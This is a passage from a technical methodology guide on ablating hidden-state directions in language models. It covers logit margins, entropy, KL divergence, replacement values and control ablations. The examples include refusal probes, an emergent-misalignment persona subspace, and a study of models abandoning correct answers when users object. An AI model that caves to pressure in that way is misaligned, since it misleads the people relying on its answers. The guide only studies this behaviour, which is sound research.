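*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same last-layer test. The researchers broke each row of the output head into a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary, called readout features. A feature about insects, for example, contributes to the rows for "bug" and "mosquito". For a chosen pair of tokens, they calculated each feature's contribution to the margin between the two, then removed the feature's direction from the state entering the original output head and measured how far the margin fell.

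Across six models, the contributions predicted the measured drops with $r^2$ between 0.83 and 0.93 for the ten features that contributed most to each margin. For ten randomly chosen features, $r^2$ was at most 0.06. For 100 ablations in each of two models, the algebraic formula for the drop agreed with running the output head on the edited state to within 0.0000005 logits.

On the three Qwen3.5 models, however, the drops were about 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as the contributions. In the two models where He and colleagues investigated the difference, overlap between features explained it. The features aren't perpendicular, so removing one direction also removes part of what overlapping features contribute. A margin drop measures everything the output head reads along the removed direction. If the researcher's label covers only some of this content, the drop overstates the contribution of what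 the label describes.

### Rank and top-k identity

Rescaling the logits doesn't change token ranks, but neither does any other change that leaves the tokens in the same order. For example, an ablation can lower the top token's margin from 10 to 0.1 without changing any rank.

Rank is too sensitive to small changes among low-ranked tokens. A vocabulary can contain thousands of tokens with similar small logits, so a tiny change in one token's logit can move it by hundreds of places. A fall from rank 2,000 to rank 3,000 may therefore mean very little, even though a fall from 1 to 2 changes which token the model outputs under greedy decoding.

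Top-k identity has two common versions. Let $T_k$ and $T'_k$ be the sets of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens before and after the ablation. The overlap is the share of the original set that remains,

$$\frac{|T_k \cap T'_k|}{k}.$$

Ordered agreement is stricter than overlap. It is the share of ranks 1 to $k$ that hold the same token before and after the removal. If the top two tokens swap places, the overlap for $k = 2$ is still 1, but the ordered agreement is 0.

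In the four-token example, the original top two tokens are "Paris" and "Lyon". After the post-norm ablation, "Lyon" ranks first and "Paris" and "Rome" tie for second, so the top-2 overlap is 1 or 0.5, depending on how the software breaks the tie. Some software picks the token with the lower vocabulary number, which is unrelated to the model's prediction.

The top-$k$ overlap depends on the gap between the scores at ranks $k$ and $k+1$. Ordered agreement also depends on every gap above that one, so more near-ties can change it. A larger $k$ also tends to put the boundary among tokens with closer scores. Reporting the gap at the boundary before and after the ablation lets a reader see whether a change in the set was clear or due to a near-tie.

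### Near-ties and rounding error

When two tokens have nearly equal logits, rounding alone can decide which one ranks first. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, and different processors add the same numbers in different orders, so the same model can give slightly different logits on different hardware. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the rounding error and the margins it must exceed to change the top token. They ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and science questions, using three types of GPU and always choosing the top token.

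Across 2.6 million positions, the median margin between the top two tokens was 4 to 19 nats, too large for rounding to matter. But about 1% of positions were within 0.1 nats of a tie. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the GPU moved the margin by a median of 0.063 nats. As a result, the output text differed between at least one pair of GPU types for 31% to 100% of the questions in each benchmark. When all calculations used 32-bit numbers, the shift was only about 0.00002 to 0.00004 nats, and the text differed for at most 0.51% of the questions.

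The median margin in BF16 was 0.125 nats at the first token that differed between two GPUs. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports the same median for flips caused by changing how many prompts the model processed together. This is likely because BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so logits of that size can differ only by multiples of 0.125. This spacing also makes exact ties common. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that rounding error matters only where several candidate tokens have substantial probability.

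Rounding affects the last-layer test less than it affects these comparisons. Both arms start from the same saved state, so rounding in the earlier layers affects them equally. Only the final norm and the output head can add a rounding difference between the arms, and running those steps with 32-bit numbers makes it very small. A researcher can estimate the remaining difference by passing the same intact states through the code twice, once singly and once in a batch. Changes in the margin no larger than the difference between those two runs are not evidence about the direction. The saved states will differ slightly on another GPU, so the list of flipped positions may not replicate exactly even if the average effect does.

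Near-ties also matter when the arithmetic is exact. Cooper and colleagues found that, below 0.1 nats, the share of positions with a margin smaller than $x$ is roughly proportional to $x$, at 6% to 17% per nat. An ablation that lowered every top token's margin by 0.05 nats would therefore flip about 0.3% to 0.9% of positions. On a large test set, that would be thousands of flips from an effect too small to change any confident prediction.

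He and colleagues give a direct measurement of how much the original margin protects the top token. They replaced the output heads of Qwen3.5 models with approximate versions built from their readout features, then compared the top tokens on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text per model:

| Positions included | Same top token | Same order of the top two, with less than 50% error in the margin |
|---|---|---|
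| All | 82–84% | 63–67% |
| Original margin of at least 2 | 97–100% | 84–96% |

Their experiment changes the output head rather than the state, but the lesson about margins also applies to changes in the state. In a separate comparison of 8,009 logit differences, the approximation's average error was between 0.64 and 0.71 logits whether the original difference was small or large. But the share of differences for which the approximation kept the right sign and came within 50% of the right size rose from 23% in the group with the smallest differences to 97% in the group with the largest. A disturbance of the same size therefore looks destructive or harmless depending on how large the original logit difference was.

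The choice of comparison token matters for the same reason. When He and colleagues compared the top token with the second-placed token, the approximation kept the right order in 82% of cases, and this rose to 94% when they used the fifth-placed token instead. A flip rate means little without the distribution of the original margins, since two directions tested on different texts can have different flip rates just because one set contains more near-ties.

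### Entropy

Entropy can be written as $H = \ln \sum_j e^{a z_j} - a \bar z_a$. When $a$ changes, the derivative of the first part is $\bar z_a$, and the derivative of the second is $-\bar z_a - a\, d\bar z_a/da$. The two mean logits cancel. The mean logit itself grows at a rate equal to the variance, which leaves

$$\frac{dH}{da} = -a\,\text{Var}_a(z).$$

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves this result. A variance can't be negative, so scaling up the logits never raises the entropy. The effect is strongest when several tokens have substantial probability and different logits. It is zero when all the logits are equal and close to zero when one token has almost all the probability. In the three-token example, the variance is 0.39, so shrinking the intact logits by 1% raises the entropy by about 0.004.

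The formula applies to one prediction at a time. Mattei and Loureiro caution that raising the temperature does not necessarily make a language model's generated text more diverse.

For a small token-specific change, the entropy changes by minus the covariance between the changes and the logits,

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_i p_i\,(\delta_i - \bar\delta)(z_i - \bar z),$$

where the bars are means under $p$. Entropy rises if the edit takes from the leading tokens and gives to the others, and it doesn't register which tokens they are. If two tokens exchange logits, the entropy is exactly the same before and after, even if the exchange has replaced the top token. Removing axis 1 comes close to this. A falls from first place to last, but the entropy only goes from 0.78 to 0.86. An ablation study that reported entropy alone would describe this as a slight loss of confidence.

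### KL divergence

The KL divergence responds to every change in the probabilities. In terms of the logits,

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \ln\sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j} - \sum_j p_j \delta_j \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\,(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2,$$

with the approximation holding for small changes. For a post-norm ablation, $\delta_i = -(x \cdot u) f_i$, so the divergence is roughly half the squared component times the variance of the footprint under the intact prediction. Doubling the component quadruples a small effect. Footprint entries for tokens that the model already considers very unlikely hardly count.

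Changes in margin can cancel out when a researcher averages them over texts, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out. If a direction favours "True" on half the texts and "False" on the other half, removing it could leave the average True–False margin unchanged. The average KL divergence could still be large, because KL divergence is never negative and so can't cancel out.

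The KL divergence doesn't show whether the model became more confident, less confident or confident about something else. It is also positive after a pure rescaling. For example, removing axis 3 and restoring the norm gives a KL divergence of 0.28 nats, even though the output head gives axis 3 no weight.

### Accuracy at its limits

Many studies report accuracy instead of these quantities. For a task with one correct next token, accuracy is the share of texts on which that token has rank 1, so it misses every change that rank misses. It also can't register further decline once it reaches 0%, or further improvement once it reaches 100%.

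Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on two tasks of 200 examples each. In the copying task, the model saw four unrelated words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. In the arithmetic task, it had to add two numbers from 1 to 20. The model scored 99.5% on copying and 0.0% on arithmetic, so no ablation could lower its arithmetic accuracy. An ablation could lower copying accuracy by moving the right word out of first place, but accuracy would not change if the model became less confident in that word and still ranked it first.

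The log-probabilities could rise or fall on both tasks. The correct word's average log-probability on the copying task was −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 0.44, so the model was quite uncertain despite its 99.5% accuracy. On arithmetic, the correct answer's average log-probability was −7.44. Huang used half the copying examples to select the five attention heads whose removal lowered the log-probability most. On the other half, removing one of these heads lowered it by 0.41 on average. The average drop for randomly chosen sets of five heads was 0.03, and none of 1,000 random sets had an average as large as the selected heads' average.

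A sensitive measurement also responds to effects other than the one being tested. Huang compared the heads' effect on copying with their effect on arithmetic and found only weak evidence that they mattered specifically for copying (p = 0.078). The evidence was weaker still in a rerun with 500 examples (p = 0.274). Part of the fall in log-probability may therefore have come from general disruption.

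A graded measurement can give plausible numbers even when the code removes the wrong thing. Huang also found a mistake in an existing implementation, which zeroed a slice of the attention output after the model had already mixed the heads together. The code still produced log-probability changes for all 144 heads, but they barely correlated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

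### Two checks that ignore scale

Two further checks, derived here from the formulas above, remove the effect of scale. They are not standard published tests.

One way to remove the effect of scale is to divide a margin by the standard deviation of all the logits, counting every token in the vocabulary equally. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither number, and multiplying the logits by $a$ multiplies both, so the ratio stays the same. The standard deviation must not use the model's probabilities as weights, because they change with the scale. The ratio is the same for the raw and the restored ablation, even where the plain margins point in opposite directions. However, it depends on the whole vocabulary, so an edit that spreads out the logits of thousands of irrelevant tokens lowers the ratio even if the margin stays the same.

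The other check is to rescale the ablated logits until they match the intact prediction as closely as possible, and then measure the KL divergence that is left:

$$R = \min_{a \ge 0}\; \text{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\text{softmax}(a z')\big).$$

If the ablation only rescales the logits, $R = 0$. The best $a$ makes the mean of the ablated logits the same under the rescaled prediction as under the intact one. The mean under the rescaled prediction rises steadily with $a$, so a simple numerical search finds the best value. If no positive $a$ makes the two means equal, the best fit is $a = 0$, which makes all tokens equally likely.

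For the three-token example, the checks give:

| Axis removed | Arm | KL divergence | KL divergence left after the fit | Margin of A over B, divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Intact | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 1 | Ablated | 0.73 | 0.31 | −2.35 |
| 1 | Ablated and restored | 0.75 | 0.31 | −2.35 |
| 3 | Ablated | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 3 | Ablated and restored | 0.28 | 0 | 0.74 |

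For axis 3, both checks remove the apparent effect of restoring the norm. For axis 1, the ablated logits rank token A last, so no positive scaling can bring their prediction closer to the intact one than a uniform prediction of one third per token. The remaining 0.31 nats is the distance between the intact and uniform predictions.

A positive $R$ is evidence of a token-specific change, but a zero $R$ doesn't rule out that the output head depends on the component. If the direction's contribution to the logits happens to be proportional to the logits themselves, removing it only rescales them, and the fit accounts for the whole change. A separate fit at each position tests whether each prediction changed only in scale, while a single fit for a whole dataset would also count ordinary variation in scale between texts as content. In a model with a soft cap, the code has to rescale the logits before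 the cap. If the head has a bias or the norm has an offset, changing the state's length no longer rescales the logits exactly, so $R$ can be slightly positive without any change in content.

Mattei and Loureiro show that, among all predictions with a given entropy, the one closest to the original is the original at a different temperature. "Closest" here means the smallest KL divergence with the two predictions in the opposite order, $\text{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)$. Removing axis 1 moved the prediction by 0.61 nats, but a change of temperature could have raised the entropy by the same amount at a divergence of about 0.009 nats. The rise in entropy therefore required very little of the movement.

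### From result patterns to readings

When $R$ is clearly positive, the remaining step is to find which tokens are responsible. Let $r_i = a z'_i - z_i$ be the change in token $i$'s logit left after the fit. If these changes are small, token $i$ accounts for a share of $R$ proportional to $p_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$. In some ablations, a few tokens account for most of $R$. In others, many tokens each contribute a little, as could happen after a shift towards common words. The table assumes that the researcher has compared the changes with rounding error and looked at the original margins.

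| Pattern | Ranks and top-k sets | Margins | KL divergence | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure rescaling | Unchanged | All multiplied by the same factor | Positive, but close to zero after the fit | The edit changed the model's confidence. There is no evidence that the direction favours particular tokens. |
| Token-specific dependence | Change where a rival's threshold is below 1 | Some change much more than others, including after division by the standard deviation | Still positive after the fit, mostly because of a few tokens | On these texts, the output head uses the component when it ranks those tokens or sets the gaps between them. |
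| Diffuse shift | Top tokens mostly stay, while lower ranks move | Small changes between many pairs | Still positive after the fit, with small shares from many tokens | The output head reads the direction, but the result doesn't connect it with a particular choice. |
| No detectable effect | Unchanged, apart from near-ties | Changes no larger than rounding error | No larger than rounding error | On these texts, the removed component has little influence on the prediction at this site. After a post-norm edit, an effect through the final norm is still possible. |

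## Directions, replacement values and control ablations

The ablations so far have mostly set the component to zero and compared the result with the intact state or a rescaled copy of it. The choice of replacement value and the choice of comparison can each create or hide an effect. The component may never be zero in practice. Removing a random direction, the usual control, may change the state so little that removing almost any fitted direction does more damage.

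### What to put in place of the component

To remove a component, a researcher has to write some other value in its place. If $c$ is the new value, the edit to a post-norm state is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot u - c)\,u.$$

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines the common choices for whole parts of a model, such as attention heads. For a single direction they become:

- Zero replacement sets $c = 0$, as in ordinary directional ablation.
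- Mean replacement sets $c = m$, the component's average over a reference set of texts.
- Resampled replacement sets $c$ to the component of a state from another text.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, because nothing in training makes it neutral. According to *Circuit Breaking* (2023), zero can even be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal.

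Final hidden states are especially prone to this problem because they often share a large common mean. In XLNet, *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found a final-layer coordinate with an average of 180. The other coordinates averaged −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77. A vector of a thousand coordinates with that spread would have a length of only about 24. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work that traced the small angles between hidden states to a shared drift in one direction. Subtracting the average state made the states point almost evenly in all directions. These models are older, and a newer one may have a smaller common mean, but averaging saved states is enough to measure it.

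Let $\mu$ be the average state, so that $m = \mu \cdot u$. Zero replacement after the norm changes the logits by

$$-(x \cdot u)\,W_U u = -(x \cdot u - m)\,W_U u \;-\; m\,W_U u.$$

The first term is the whole effect of mean replacement and varies from text to text. The second is the same for every text, so it works like a fixed bias added to the output head.

Suppose the component equals 10 on every input, and the footprint entries of "Paris" and "Lyon" are 0.2 and 0. Zero replacement lowers the logit of "Paris" by 2 relative to "Lyon" on every text, which reverses their order wherever "Paris" led by less than 2. Mean replacement and resampling both replace 10 with 10, so they change nothing. The reversals under zero replacement show only that the output head depends on a constant, as it would on a bias term. They are not evidence that the model uses a property, because a component that never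 varies carries no information about the text.

Most components vary around their mean. If the standard deviation is $s$, the root-mean-square distance that the edit moves the state is $\sqrt{m^2 + s^2}$ for zero replacement, $s$ for mean replacement, and $\sqrt{2}\,s$ for resampling from an independent text:

| Replacement | Component always 10 | Mean 10, standard deviation 1 | Mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
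|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 10.05 | 1 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Resampled | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, about 99% of the squared distance under zero replacement comes from the constant.

Kazei's refusal probe gives an example of a component with a nonzero mean. Its cosine averages 0.36 before refusals and 0.10 before wrong answers. Both averages are above zero, so replacing the component with zero lowers it for a typical state in either group. Replacing it with the mean over equal numbers of each would set the cosine to about 0.23, which moves the two groups towards each other and is closer to removing the difference between them.

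### A mean-centred ablation of language

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used mean replacement on directions that separate one language from another. He collected hidden states for 20,000 pairs of translated sentences and subtracted each layer's mean $\mu_\ell$. He then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the states vary most, and kept the component $d_\ell$ that best separated the two languages. His ablation is

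$$h'_\ell = h_\ell - \big((h_\ell - \mu_\ell)\cdot d_\ell\big)\,d_\ell,$$

which sets the component to $\mu_\ell \cdot d_\ell$. The formula works at the pre-norm site too.

On Chinese prompts, 89.0% of the characters that Qwen 3.5-2B generated were Chinese. Ablating early and middle layers left this share unchanged, but ablating the last of the 24 layers cut it to 17.6%, and the model mostly wrote English instead. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, ablating the last layer cut the share from 93.4% to 26%. The edit keeps the common mean, so removing that mean can't explain the fall.

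General disruption is harder to rule out. Srivastav reports random controls of matched size for steering, but not for this ablation. When steering at layer 18 of Qwen, the language direction raised the Chinese share to 99.4% on English prompts, while random directions raised it to only 2.7%. But in Llama's late layers, random directions also caused some drift between languages, and steering the last layer of either model often made it repeat itself. A random ablation of equal size at the last layer would show how much of the fall is specific to the language direction.

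The mean also depends on the reference texts. Srivastav weighted the two languages equally, so the replacement value lies midway between their averages. If 90% of the reference sentences had been English, the value would have been close to the English average, and the edit would have steered Chinese states towards English as well as removing information.

Even a balanced mean can be a value that almost no real state has, such as 10 when the component is near 8 for one class and near 12 for the other. Resampling avoids this by taking the value from a real text, but it may put a component typical of true statements into the state for a false one. The result also depends on which text supplies the value, so the researcher has to average over several draws.

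Resampling usually increases the loss more than mean replacement does. If the ablation is applied after the norm and there is no soft cap, a token's log-probability is a concave function of the logits, so when the draws of $c$ have mean $m$, the average log-probability under resampling is never higher than under mean replacement. A larger loss under resampling is therefore not evidence that the component contains more information.

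The choice of replacement value can matter a lot in larger edits. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the parts of a model it had identified as responsible for a prediction and replaced all the others. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, but in only 3% with resampled values. Zeros scored higher partly because they also removed the parts that had been working against the predicted token.

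Replacing the component $x \cdot u$ with a value $c$ changes the squared length of the state to $\|x\|^2 - (x \cdot u)^2 + c^2$. The state gets longer if $c$ is larger in magnitude than the original component. For nonzero $c$, the scale-only control has to use the measured ratio of lengths, because $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$ is correct only for zero replacement. Restoring the original length would also rescale $c$, so under mean replacement the component would no longer equal the mean.

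### How little a random direction removes

Take any $d$ perpendicular directions in hidden-state space. By Pythagoras, the squared components of a state along them add up to its squared length. A random direction is equally likely to point anywhere, so on average it accounts for $1/d$ of the total:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x \cdot r)^2\big] = \frac{\|x\|^2}{d}.$$

At $d = 4096$, the component along a random direction holds on average 0.024% of the state's squared length. Zeroing a component of that size moves the state by about 1.6% of its length and shortens it by about 0.012%. Zeroing the component along a fitted direction whose cosine with the state is 0.3 moves the state by 30% of its length and shortens it by 4.6%. Ablating a random direction therefore hardly tests the effect of shortening the state or moving it by that much.

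Fitted directions usually capture much more variance than random ones. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) found that the fitted direction captured 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance across five sets of text representations, while random directions averaged 0.049% to 0.259%.

Removing several random directions together has the same weakness. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared a fitted subspace of $k$ directions with a random one in a residual stream of dimension $d = 5{,}120$. The paper acknowledges that the random subspace captures a share of only about $k/d$, while the fitted one captures much more. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of this particular subspace from the effect of any subspace the model measurably uses.

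An experiment by Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, illustrates the problem. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct received 100 requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. It answered some and asked a clarifying question on others. He fitted a difference of means on half the requests, ablated it at all 80 layers while the model responded to the other half, and then swapped the halves. A panel of language models classified the responses. The counts are out of 50:

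| Test half | Clarifying questions, intact | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed | Responses whose text changed after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 9 | 19 | 42 |
| Second | 23 | 5 | 23 | 44 |

The random ablation altered most responses but hardly changed how often the model asked for clarification. Jalal-Kamali fairly concludes that the random edit had an effect and that the behaviour persisted. But the number of altered responses is a poor measure of the edit's size, because under greedy decoding a small edit that reverses one near-tie between tokens can change every later word.

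The model's states have 8,192 coordinates, so ablating a random direction removes on average only 0.012% of a state's squared length at each layer. The fitted and random directions had equal norm because both were unit vectors, but that doesn't make the edits equally large. The experiment shows that not every ablation changes the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour would stay the same under other ablations as large as the fitted one.

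### Matching the control to the rival explanation

A useful control shares a feature of the real ablation that might explain the result. There are at least three such features, and matching one can leave the others unmatched:

| Control | How to build it | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Variance-matched | Ablate another direction along which the component varies as much between texts | Removing any direction with this much variation has the same effect |
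| Displacement-matched | Subtract $(x \cdot u)\,r$, where $r$ is a random unit vector | Moving the state this far has the same effect |
| Length-matched | Ablate a vector that has the same cosine with the state as $u$ | Removing any component this large, and shortening the state this much, has the same effect |

For a variance-matched direction, take two principal components $p_1$ and $p_2$ with variances $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2$ on either side of the target variance $v$. The unit vector

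$$r = \sqrt{\frac{v - \lambda_2}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}}\;p_1 \pm \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_1 - v}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}}\;p_2$$

has variance $v$. Different pairs and signs give many such controls. Under mean replacement, matching the variance also matches the average squared distance moved. Under zero replacement it doesn't, because the two directions can have different means.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) used displacement matching on the multimodal model Chameleon-7B. Removing a fitted vision–language direction changed the paper's effect score by 15.22 percentage points. As controls, the experimenters made edits along 20 random directions, scaled to move each token's state as far as the real edit did. The controls changed the score by an average of −1.88 points, with a standard deviation of 3.56, and none reached the real effect.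 Moving the states that far in an arbitrary direction therefore does not explain the result well.

A displacement-matched control usually makes the state longer, while the real ablation makes it shorter. The random vector $r$ is nearly perpendicular to the state, so adding it multiplies the length by about $\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}$, whereas the ablation multiplies it by $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$. At $\kappa = 0.6$, the control state is 17% longer than the intact state and the ablated state is 20% shorter. This difference in length could cause part of any difference between their results.

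The length-matched control removes this difference. For each state, pick a random unit vector $q$ perpendicular to $x$ and set

$$r = \kappa\,\frac{x}{\|x\|} + \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\;q.$$

Then $x \cdot r = x \cdot u$, and ablating $r$ gives

$$x - (x \cdot r)\,r = (1-\kappa^2)\,x - \kappa\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\|x\|\,q.$$

The real ablation has the same form, with the direction of the part of $u$ perpendicular to $x$ in place of $q$. Both edits shrink the original state by the same factor and add a shift of the same length perpendicular to it. They differ only in the direction of that shift, so this control matches the size of the displacement as well as the length of the edited state.

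In the three-token example, the state (3, 4, 12) has a component of 3 along axis 1. Two other unit vectors with the same component give:

| Vector removed | Edited state | Top token | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4, 12) | A | 0.80 |
| Axis 1 | (0, 4, 12) | B | −1.60 |
| (0, 0.997, −0.082) | (3, 1.01, 12.25) | A | 2.00 |
| (0, −0.847, 0.532) | (3, 6.54, 10.40) | B | −0.22 |

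All three edits move the state by 3 and leave it with a length of 12.65. Removing axis 1 reduces A's lead more than either control does. But one control widens that lead and the other reverses it, so a comparison needs many draws of the control direction, not just one.

In a large hidden-state space, most random sideways shifts point in directions where real states hardly vary, and the output head may respond weakly to shifts in those directions. Taking $q$ from the difference between two other states, after removing the part along $x$, gives a more realistic shift. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) solved a similar problem by building controls from other features active in the same state, adding them in random order until the combined vector was about as long as the one removed.

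### Shuffled labels and failed directions

To test the procedure that produced the direction, which geometric controls don't test, a researcher can shuffle the labels among the training texts, fit a new direction in exactly the same way and ablate it. If this has the same effect as ablating the real direction, the effect came from the procedure or the choice of texts and not from the labeled property.

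Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. He then tested whether the model's later explanation of its answer depended on which option the sentence had named. In all three runs of the model with the strongest effect, the fitted direction had a larger effect than a random direction matched to the covariance of the states. The result would have passed if the random direction had been the only control, but a direction fitted with scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect with edits of similar size.

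One possible reason is that his procedure fits directions to the differences between paired prompts. Scrambling the labels hides which option each prompt named, but every difference still comes from changing the named option. The scrambled direction may therefore still capture a general effect of changing the sentence, but not which option was named.

Shuffled directions can also lie close to the real one. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) computed a steering direction in Qwen3-14B by averaging the differences between 128 paired examples. They made 320 control directions by reversing the signs of randomly chosen differences. A quarter of these controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the original direction, and the four that had a larger effect than the original had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. The standard deviation of the cosines was 0.577, compared with 0.014 for ordinary random directions.

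Their explanation is that the individual differences already point largely along their average. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the original direction, the expected spread of the cosines is approximately

$$A = \frac{\sqrt{\text{mean}_i\,(d_i \cdot u)^2}}{\sqrt{\text{mean}_i\,\|d_i\|^2}}.$$

Collecting more pairs doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap between the controls and the real direction, because the number of pairs cancels. Overlap is a bigger problem for ablation than for steering, because removing $u$ and removing $-u$ are the same edit. A control whose cosine with the real direction is −0.9 therefore overlaps as much as one with a cosine of 0.9. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these cosines, which a researcher can compute without running the model.

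Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, used a direction that had failed validation as a negative control. They wanted to know why models abandon correct answers when a user objects. For each of eight models, they fitted a direction and required it to reach an AUROC of 0.70 on held-out questions and to beat a shuffled-label threshold. They then removed the direction at every layer in three of the models:

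| Model | AUROC | Validation | Change in the rate of abandoning a correct answer for a wrong one, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | Failed | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | Passed | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | Passed | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Aamir and Bin Adil take the failed direction as evidence that the intervention doesn't generally disturb this behaviour. But the interval for that direction's effect includes −4.8 points, the effect found in Qwen2.5-7B. The difference between the two effects is about −2.7 points, with an interval of roughly −8.0 to +2.7 if the runs are independent. The control also comes from a much smaller model. A failed direction from Qwen2.5-7B, tested on the same questions, would be a better comparison.

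They also suggest that a direction's AUROC on the validation test predicts its causal effect. This is still a hypothesis, because the three estimated changes don't consistently rise or fall with AUROC.

### Sweeping the removal strength

Some researchers remove the component gradually, by multiplying the subtracted vector by a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If they remove it at an earlier layer, later blocks may respond to intermediate strengths in ways that full removal doesn't predict. If they remove it after the final norm, a text's top token changes at the lowest strength where another token's logit overtakes it. The curve of flipped texts then just counts the texts whose threshold is below each strength, so a smooth curve doesn't independently confirm that the model uses the direction.

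The sweep over the strength $\alpha$ shows how fragile the original predictions were. If many texts flip at $\alpha = 0.05$, near-ties account for much of the effect. The sweep also allows comparisons between directions at equal distance. To move a state as far as fully removing a direction with a cosine of 0.3 does, a random direction with a cosine of 0.016 would need a strength of about 19. At that strength, the edit reverses the random component and makes it 18 times as large instead of removing it, so it is a control for displacement.

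Another option is to compare directions at strengths that disturb unrelated predictions equally. Luo and colleagues chose each direction's steering strength so that the KL divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11, then compared the effects on the target behaviour. Ordinary random directions still had 26.5% of the original direction's effect on average. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used a similar control across 109 steering settings. The fitted directions raised the target score by 0.124 on average, while the effects of controls matched on length, matched on KL divergence or made by shuffling labels stayed near zero. An ablation study could make the same comparison by varying the ablation strength for a direction and its control, then comparing their effects at strengths that give equal KL divergence on unrelated text.

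### The counter-language study

The published experiment closest to the last-layer test uses bracket strings instead of ordinary text. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with 64-dimensional states on strings that mix several types of bracket. A closing bracket is valid only if an opening bracket of the same type is still unmatched. Each type's depth is its number of unmatched opening brackets, and the model can predict every valid next token by tracking which depths are above zero.

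The model scored perfectly on validation strings. Singh trained linear probes to read the depth for each bracket type from the final states and took the main direction of each probe's weights. He removed this direction at strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, then passed the edited states only through the model's original linear decoder. With six bracket types, the share of strings with every prediction correct fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Because the weights stayed fixed and the edit could not affect any later layer, the result is good evidence that the decoder depends on the removed components.

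The strength of that dependence is less clear. The decoder applies a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, to each logit separately instead of using a softmax, and accepts a token if the result is above 0.5, which happens exactly when its logit is above zero. A fall from 0.1 to −0.1 therefore counts as much as a fall from 8 to −8. Adding the same constant to every logit can also change which tokens the model accepts, though it would not change the output of a softmax.

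The sequence score magnifies small losses further, as Singh notes, because one wrong position makes the whole string wrong. If 90% of positions were correct and the errors were independent, only 0.5% of 50-token strings would be correct. Per-position accuracy is more informative, and it fell less sharply.

The missing scale-only arm matters only if the decoder has a bias. Without one, shrinking the state can't move any logit across zero, so a loss of length couldn't explain the collapse. But if the state contributes 2 to a token's logit and the bias is −1.5, the logit is 0.5 and the model accepts the token. Shrinking the state by 30% reduces the logit to −0.1, and the model rejects the token. Singh describes the decoder only as a linear layer with a sigmoid, which leaves open whether it has a bias.

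The random-direction control is also inconclusive. In 64 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of 0.125 with the state. If the probe direction had a cosine of 0.6, removing it would move the state almost five times as far as removing a typical random direction would.

The edit also sets the component to zero without centring it first. If the component ran from 4 at depth zero to 9 at depth five, zero would lie outside that range, and some errors could come from the unusual value. Replacing the component with its mean would test this. This control and the other missing ones need only the saved states and the decoder, so they would take little compute.

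Singh also suggests that the collapse is evidence that there are no other encodings that could compensate. Testing that claim would require refitting a probe or decoder.

### A procedure for running and reporting the test

1. Split the texts before fitting anything. One part is for fitting the direction, the mean and the shuffled-label controls, another for choosing the site and other settings, and the last for a single final test. Different versions of the same question belong in the same part. Eftekharizadeh divides his questions this way. With few texts, a researcher can swap halves, as Jalal-Kamali did, and report the cosine between the two fitted directions, which was 0.82 in his experiment.

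2. Choose the main measurement, the replacement value and the number of controls before opening the test part. Confirm on held-out texts that the direction still separates the classes.

3. Save each test state once and run every arm on it. The basic arms are intact, scale-only, zero replacement, mean replacement, resampled replacement and the zero-replaced state with its length restored. The control arms are length-matched, variance-matched and shuffled-label directions, plus a direction that failed validation in the same model if one exists. Ordinary random directions are still useful as a minimum standard. At the pre-norm site, the scale-only and restored arms serve only as code checks.

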